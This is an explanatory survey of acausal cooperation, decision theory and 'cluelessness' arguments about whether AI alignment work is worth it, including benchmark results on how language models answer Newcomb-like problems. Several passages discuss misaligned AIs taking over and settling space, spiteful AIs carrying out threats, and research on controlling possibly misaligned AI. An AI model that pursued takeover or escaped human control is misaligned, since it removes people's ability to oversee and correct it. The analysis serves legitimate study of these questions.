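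Under the same assumption, an agent can safely learn many things. Finnveden shows that evidence about a correlation doesn't change the expected amount of influence, unless the evidence is about the agent's own choice or something caused by it. An influence of 0.5 may turn out to be 1 or 0, but the average is still 0.5. Gathering evidence can therefore be worthwhile if it takes few resources. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and that a test will show their influence over each other to be either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. If they cooperate without testing, they each lose 10 cents on average. If they test first and cooperate only when the influence is 0.5, they each gain 25 cents on average, minus the price of the test.

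When influence runs in only one direction, the information worth having can be surprising. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice may influence Bob, Bob may influence Carol, and Carol may influence Alice. Each link has an even chance of being perfect or absent, and each person can pay $1 to send someone $3. If Alice always pays Carol, she gains 50 cents on average. If she spends 10 cents to check whether she influences Bob, and pays only if she does, she gains 15 cents, because Bob would likewise pay only if he influenced Carol. If she instead checks whether Carol influences her, and pays only if Carol does, she gains 90 cents. Finnveden finds it "quite wild" that agents should investigate who can influence them rather than whom they can influence, and says he is still puzzled by it.

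Forethought warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, could quickly expand what we know about distant civilizations. It recommends working out beforehand what is safe to learn. Updateless reasoning partly addresses the problem, but Forethought considers it far from a full solution.

### Traits that matter in any successor

Whether or not a successor is aligned, it could deal well or badly with other civilizations. Forethought lists traits that would make even a misaligned AI better for them, starting with its decision theory. An AI that considers only what its actions cause has no reason to help anyone beyond its reach or to give in to their threats. An AI that accepts acausal reasoning could have reason to do both, so it also needs a sound policy on threats. Universe-wide values have a similar drawback. An AI that cares only about its own surroundings can't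 gain anything from distant agents, but they can't hurt it either.

Another trait is the absence of spite, where spite means a desire to frustrate what others want. Suppose that carrying out a failed threat uses 1 unit of the threatener's resources and destroys 5 of the victim's. An ordinary agent with nothing more to gain would not carry it out, but an agent that values each unit others lose at more than a fifth of a unit of its own would, which also makes its threats more believable. Forethought notes that some humans are sadistic, so spite can arise naturally, and suspects that AIs are more likely to develop it if they train only on zero-sum games.

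Diminishing returns to resources make an AI easier to trade with and also less willing to fight. Suppose an AI has 50 units and could start a war that would leave it with either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. If it values every unit equally, war and peace are equally good. If it instead values resources at the square root of their quantity, peace is worth about 7.1 and war is worth 5 on average.

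The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of porous values in 2014. An AI with porous values cares about something that others can provide almost anywhere with very few resources. In the earlier example, civilizations with human-like values gave up 30 galaxies' worth of flourishing to get 50 from a misaligned AI, a net gain of 20. If the AI wanted something that one planet could supply, the net gain would be almost 50. But other civilizations could also supply it, including some that want the AI's galaxies for purposes humans would hate, and competition among them could raise the amount they have to give the AI.

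Developers might be able to instill some of these traits even if they can't make an AI accept human control. Forethought suggests studying how training shapes AI personalities and choosing methods that tend to produce the right ones. Training an AI to behave well in test cases may not be enough, since the change could be too shallow to last once humans have lost control.

### Norms shared among civilizations

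Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that civilizations should work out what the whole population of civilizations would value and provide that, because getting many of them to respond at once is more efficient than trading with one distant partner at a time. Civilizations can also agree on norms and uphold them by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something close to this when they ask what beings who reflect on how to behave would agree on.

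Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, people's skin and countries' borders. Respecting a boundary means not crossing it without consent. The norm would require civilizations to get some form of consent before filling another's region with copies of themselves or with their ideas, so it would forbid the manipulation of vulnerable minds that worries Dai. Critch doesn't argue at length that aliens would accept the norm. He says such norms don't solve AI safety, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them.

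Bostrom (2024) makes a related argument in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be distant superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. The host may have norms, and it could influence regions it doesn't control by predicting how their inhabitants behave and basing its actions elsewhere on those predictions. Bostrom argues that humans should build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI could use some of its resources for its own purposes, but the host's norms, rather than the AI's own view of what is fair, would determine how much.

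His argument is partly prudential, since the host may be able to affect things we care about, and partly moral. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you have some reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The host may also know more about morality than we do. But nobody has heard from the host, so people who try to follow its norms have to guess, and they could easily attribute their own preferences to it.

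Bostrom thinks the host probably cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on its decision theory and on how easily a limited amount of resources can satisfy it. He expects human values to be easy to satisfy with limited resources, because most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources for competing purposes, the host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if nearly all misaligned AIs want the same thing and make up most of the host, they might welcome another.

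A misaligned superintelligence might follow the norms out of prudence as reliably as an aligned one would, in which case the norms would add little to the case for alignment. But if following them requires moral motivation, an AI that lacks it may not comply. Bostrom also says it might be technically easier to give an AI easily satisfied goals than to align it fully with human wishes.

### How language models reason about these problems

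Current models offer some evidence about one of these traits, their decision theory. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is informative about how similar agents behave. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, they found that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers.

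The best models now answer nearly all of the first group correctly, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report 98% for Claude Fable 5 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Their index also tests whether models' beliefs are consistent and how well they judge arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI risk. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, where the highest achievable score is probably about 91. A successor in a commitment race would need this broader kind of judgment, since nobody has verified answers to questions about bargaining with aliens.

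The trend in attitudes has continued. On the benchmark, models that score better on the factual questions are more likely to reject the causal answer on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. It is unclear why. Better models may find the evidential answer more convincing, or they may have learned it from forums where it is popular. Some may defer to what they think others believe. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only the closed one when prompted to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

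DTBench mostly can't distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, because the two theories usually recommend the same choice. A commenter under *opus 4 7 part 1 the model card* looked at the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. The two theories agree on 13 of them, and ordinary evidential reasoning differs from the functional theory on only two, so most of the model's departures from the evidential answer don't indicate that it prefers the functional one.

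A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models and found that 84% on average favored evidential theory. The models scored 94% on questions about evidential theory but 49% on questions about causal theory, so some of the apparent preference may reflect trouble with causal reasoning.

Stated preferences can also be hard to interpret. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took only the closed box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. When the prize in that box was cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. These two models may have applied evidential theory more faithfully than the rest, though the post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. With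 a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes is worth about $1,010 by evidential reasoning, and taking only the closed box is worth about $991. Taking only the closed box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

Models' reasons for cooperating also matter. Kundu and colleagues had models play a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar their opponent was, then had another model classify their reasoning. Nearly all of it appealed to the player's own payoff and very little to the common good. As similarity rose, models argued more often from correlated choices, which is the kind of reasoning ECL needs. These arguments appeared in up to 96% of cases. But when models read each other's reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they consistently rated it high. An AI with the same tendency could give resources to distant agents whose choices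 have little connection with its own. Cooperation also became much harder to achieve with more than two players, and ECL would involve an enormous number.

Training can change these attitudes without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Cooperating takes one point from the player and gives the copy two. The training method samples 16 answers to the same prompt, scores each against the others, and reinforces those that beat the average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though each would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all defected.

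After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and two switched the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their preferred theory in all 100 trials. The experimenters designed the setup to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think it very unlikely that developers will train models on such pure versions of the dilemma. Ordinary training with many interacting agents might push in the same direction more weakly but for much longer. Developers might also find it easy to reverse the effect by training for the attitudes they want.

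## Whether the case for alignment survives imprecise probabilities

Most of the numbers in this debate are guesses, and the people who offer them say so. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, by Chi and Aldred, quotes a guess by Paul Christiano that working out what ECL recommends, and building an AI that acts on it, might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI. Christiano added that there was a reasonable chance that the answer was close to 0% or 100%, and later thought 20% was too low. The 20% is an average over these possibilities, so it depends on how likely each one is. Some philosophers think we often have no good grounds for saying how likely such possibilities are, and that we should then leave the average open too.

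### Beliefs without single numbers

Imprecise credences represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In an example from *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), an agent's credence that pausing AI development would lower existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65. She doesn't have to consider the middle of this range more likely to be right than the ends. If she did weight the numbers, she could average them into a single credence.

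An option then has one expected value for each admissible distribution. The usual rule, maximality, counts one option as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every admissible distribution. Suppose a project beats doing nothing by 3 units under one distribution and loses by 1 under another. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, any small bonus would make the project better, but with a bonus of 0.1 it still loses by 0.9 under the second distribution.

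The rule can rank options even when their ranges are wide, because it compares them within each distribution. Suppose an aligned successor could be worth anything from 1 to 1,000, but a misaligned AI is worth half as much under every distribution. Alignment is then better, even though the two ranges overlap from 1 to 500.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* for imprecise probabilities because many consequences of our actions have occurred to us only vaguely or not at all, so any exact value for them would be arbitrary. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences, everywhere, can't justify preferring any action to any other.

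Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that credences should be single numbers. Critics often object that imprecise credences let people pass up free money. Suppose an agent's credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. Another pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has an expected loss at some probability in that range, so she may refuse both, although taking both would earn her $5 whatever the weather. DiGiovanni replies that arguments about exploiting such agents depend on the assumption that each choice must be judged apart from earlier choices. He finds that assumption much less plausible than his own premises.

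### A project that could help or hurt

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this approach to research on keeping possibly misaligned AI systems from doing harm. The research aims to prevent an AI takeover, but it could also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from better safety work. He divides the long-run future into four outcomes and offers what he calls wild guesses about how much the project changes the probability of each and how good each would be:

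| Long-run outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs settle space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

To get the project's net effect, multiply each change in probability by the value of the outcome and add up the results. DiGiovanni does this for three pairs of cases. In one pair, only the value of benevolent human control differs, falling from 2.0 to 0.2:

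| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Value after the fall | Contribution after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

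The project makes a takeover two percentage points less likely in both cases, but only half of that probability goes to benevolent humans, so they have to do about twice as well as the AIs for the project to be worthwhile. The break-even value is 1.42.

A value of 0.2 means that benevolent humans do less than a third as well as misaligned AIs. Greenblatt had earlier guessed that human control is six times as good as AI control. If the AIs were worth 0.3 and benevolent humans 1.8, the same project would have a net effect of +0.0118. The sign of the net effect therefore depends on whether the set should include distributions in which humans do as badly as 0.2.

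In the other two pairs, the values stay fixed and the project's effects change. In one, the project makes a takeover half a percentage point less likely in the good case and half a point more likely in the bad case, and the total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. Misaligned AIs are worth 0 here, so the added takeover risk doesn't lower the total by itself. The total falls because the project takes more probability from "anything else", which is worth 0.5, in the bad case. In the last pair, the project makes a takeover 0.2 percentage points less likely in both cases. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the total is +0.0010. If they get a fifth of it and the rest goes to other outcomes worth −0.2, the total is −0.0003.

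### How distant cooperation widens the ranges

The range for benevolent humans is so wide partly because DiGiovanni is unsure how they would compare with AIs in how much they reflect before fixing their values, how they approach philosophy, and how cooperative they are. These traits would also affect how a successor deals with distant civilizations. In *Cluelessness*, he lists possible interactions with other universes among the things we understand too poorly to trust our intuitions about.

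Suppose that a human successor is worth 1.0 and a misaligned AI 0.3 before counting acausal dealings with distant civilizations, and that these dealings could add anything from −0.5 to +1 to either figure. The human successor is then worth between 0.5 and 2, and the AI between −0.2 and 1.3. If the dealings go equally well whoever is in charge, alignment is worth 0.7 under every distribution, so the uncertainty makes no difference. If they can go well for one successor and badly for the other, alignment is worth anywhere from −0.8 to 2.2. Alignment remains better as long as the dealings add less than 0.7 more to the AI's value than to the human successor's.

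In the earlier model with square-root returns, the value of alignment depended on how common successors with human values were, but it was positive at all three shares. Someone who can't choose among those shares can therefore still prefer alignment. But that model leaves out threats, and a feud of the kind Kokotajlo describes could make an aligned successor's dealings go much worse than a misaligned AI's.

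Aliens also affect the value of "anything else", since they may do better or worse than we would with the space we leave unused. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* criticizes an earlier argument by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen for understating how uncertain we should be, because it leaves out what aliens would otherwise do.

### When a small probability takes over the estimate

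A commenter under Chi and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argued that this uncertainty affects the overall expected value of an action even for someone who doubts that acausal influence exists. Suppose you give acausal influence a 10% chance of being real, and that the action's expected value is anywhere from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹ if it is real and 10²⁰ if it isn't. The overall expected value then runs from about −5 × 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰. The ordinary benefit is still included, but it barely changes either end of the range because it is about 30 orders of magnitude smaller in absolute size.

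The whole range is positive only if the probability of acausal influence is below about one in 5 × 10³⁰, and very few people could claim to be that sure of causal decision theory.

The calculation assumes that a unit of value counts equally under causal and acausal theories, so the larger stakes dominate. Someone who rejects that assumption might avoid the conclusion, depending on how she handles uncertainty about decision theory. The commenter added that using precise probabilities would not make the ordinary benefit important again. It would be suspicious if the acausal effects were almost exactly zero, since even slight evidence in one direction is multiplied across a vast universe.

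Imprecision undermines the case only if the range also includes negative values. If acausal influence made an action worth between 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵¹, the estimate would be extremely imprecise, but the action would still be better than doing nothing. For alignment, Wei Dai's expectation that misaligned AIs would harm distant civilizations supports a positive range, while the danger of feuds is a reason to include negative values. If DiGiovanni is right that our choices are evidence mainly about agents who share our values, acausal influence mostly multiplies the good or harm we do, as judged by those values, and is less likely to turn one into the other.

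Having many similar agents doesn't remove the problem, because some of their mistakes would be the same and wouldn't cancel out. If humans overestimate how good their own values are, similar agents may well overestimate theirs.

Chi and Aldred think such worries are valid but don't think they count against ECL in particular. If acausal influence is real, a person who ignores it and works on farm animal welfare also has unpredictable distant effects. They also consider the suggestion that we should act as though the universe were small, since we would at least know what to do then. This makes them uncomfortable because the same principle would require many other wagers on whichever world is easiest to understand.

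### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026, an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries. According to *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), the three judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded prizes but said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. All three were already sympathetic to arguments of this kind, so the result isn't strong evidence that the critiques fail.

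In an entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Michael Dickens defends acting on one's best guess. He points out that people eat sandwiches without being able to list everything that might go wrong. They also forecast wars and elections with some success without knowing every mechanism involved, and Dickens sees predictions about the far future as a harder version of the same task. He adds that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgment can have good grounds that nobody can state.

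DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He thinks comparisons fail once they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In his view, comparisons involving sandwiches are well short of that point, while those involving the good of the whole universe are past it. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), objects that it is unclear where that point is. The analogy with mathematics is also weak, since mathematicians eventually find out which of their hunches were right, while nobody gets feedback on hunches about distant civilizations.

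At the midpoints of DiGiovanni's ranges, the project lowers the chance of takeover by half a percentage point and splits that probability equally between benevolent humans and "anything else". Its net effect is about +0.0019, so a person who trusts the midpoints as best guesses should support it. But without the contribution from "anything else", the outcome people know least about, the total would be only +0.00025.

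Dickens would treat the considerations nobody has thought of as cancelling out. In his example, Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects. You can think of reasons why either might be heavier, but it still seems reasonable to expect neither to be. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which way the undiscovered considerations point doesn't show that they balance exactly. Discovering one of them should also change what we expect of the rest. For example, someone who learns that safety research has been speeding up AI development might reasonably suspect that it has other bad effects.

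West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that much of our unawareness comes from not having had time to work out the implications of what we already know. On this model, one can estimate how likely further thought is to change a decision, and stop when that chance is low enough. This could help with questions about bargaining or decision theory, which people can study by reasoning alone, but it helps less with what distant civilizations value, because we may lack the relevant facts altogether.

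### Verdicts without unanimity

Other replies accept imprecise credences but dispute what follows from them. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, imagines someone with no idea whether a claim is true. She has three options: a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 if it is false, and an act that saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain option under every probability distribution she considers, since some put the claim's probability close to 0 and others close to 1. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the gambles, she expects to save 50 lives whatever the probability of the claim. The coin toss is better than saving one life under every distribution, so at least one impartial preference is justified.

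Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that aren't best under any admissible distribution and may choose any option that is uniquely best under at least one. Alignment work could easily pass this test, but so could a project that works against it. Clifton makes a similar point about jobs. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He would therefore not let such weak support override other moral views. Thornley also proposed an easy way to rule out options, by checking whether they could be better than slightly different versions of themselves, but conceded in the comments that this check doesn't work.

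In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) proposes giving up the demand for unanimity and letting options be better to a degree. He objects that under maximality, an option worth between −0.001 and a million does not count as better than doing nothing, while a tiny piece of evidence that raises the lower end above zero makes it clearly better. One simple measure of degree takes the range of an option's possible advantage and divides its midpoint by half its width, giving a number between −1 and 1 whenever the range includes zero.

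On DiGiovanni's figures, the difference in value between benevolent humans and misaligned AIs runs from −0.8 to 2. The midpoint is 0.6 and half the width is 1.4, so on Vinding's measure human control is better to degree 0.43. If every combination of DiGiovanni's ranges is admissible, the research project's net effect runs from about −0.085 to +0.092, and the project is better than nothing only to degree 0.04. Someone using this measure could therefore favor an aligned successor but have almost no reason to favor the research project as a way of getting one.

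The measure is also sensitive to the ends of the range. In the commenter's example, the action is better to degree one third, but if the worst acausal outcome were −10⁵¹ instead of −5 × 10⁵⁰, the degree would be practically zero. DiGiovanni thinks the ends are usually so vague that nobody can say which option is better even to a degree.

Clifton raises a different objection. If Vinding's rule compares options by their separate ranges, adding the same background prospect to both can reverse their order. In an example from Vinding's reply, option A ranges from −1 to 1 and option B from −2 to 0, so A ranks higher. With the background added, A ranges from −2 to 0 and B from −1 to 1, so B ranks higher. Everything that distant civilizations do regardless of our choices is background of this kind, and there may be an enormous amount of it. Vinding isn't sure the reversal is a mistake. For a choice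 about alignment, though, it seems safer to calculate the difference between the options under each distribution before looking at the range of those differences, as in the figures above.

### The assumptions that matter for alignment

A person can also keep the rule but apply it only to the consequences they aren't clueless about, which is called "bracketing." DiGiovanni says this arguably favors causes with near-term benefits. Preventing an AI takeover could be one of them, since it might save people alive today, and the decision would ignore effects on distant civilizations. But bracketing those effects leaves open whether a given project makes a takeover less likely, and the range for this in DiGiovanni's table also includes zero.

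DiGiovanni thinks people who prefer best guesses, and so must weigh all consequences, should instead include as many speculative considerations as possible. Acausal cooperation is an obvious candidate. ECL therefore matters a great deal to someone who defends alignment this way, though it hardly matters to those who bracket.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) describes a more pragmatic response. If DiGiovanni is right, no action is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming that he is wrong. He answers that only impartial reasons would fail to favor any action. A person could then decide based on other reasons she may have, such as honesty, compassion, or wanting the people she knows to survive.

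Another argument for alignment holds even under maximality, but it needs the strong assumption that an aligned successor would reliably choose well. It extends Christiano's point that an aligned successor leaves time to think before doing anything irreversible. If the successor found a better use for its galaxies, including whatever a misaligned AI would have done with them, it could choose that. Under this assumption, and setting threats aside, the successor would be worth at least as much as a misaligned AI under every distribution, and cases in which the AI is worth 0.7 and humans 0.2 would no longer be admissible. Those cases are plausible only if benevolent humans fix their values before reflecting enough, or reflect badly.

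This would show that a reflective successor is worth having, but not that any particular project makes one more likely. Vinding suggests improving people's ability to make good decisions later, partly because they could then act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that any concrete way of doing this would also affect which values end up controlling the future, and that those effects could outweigh the benefit.
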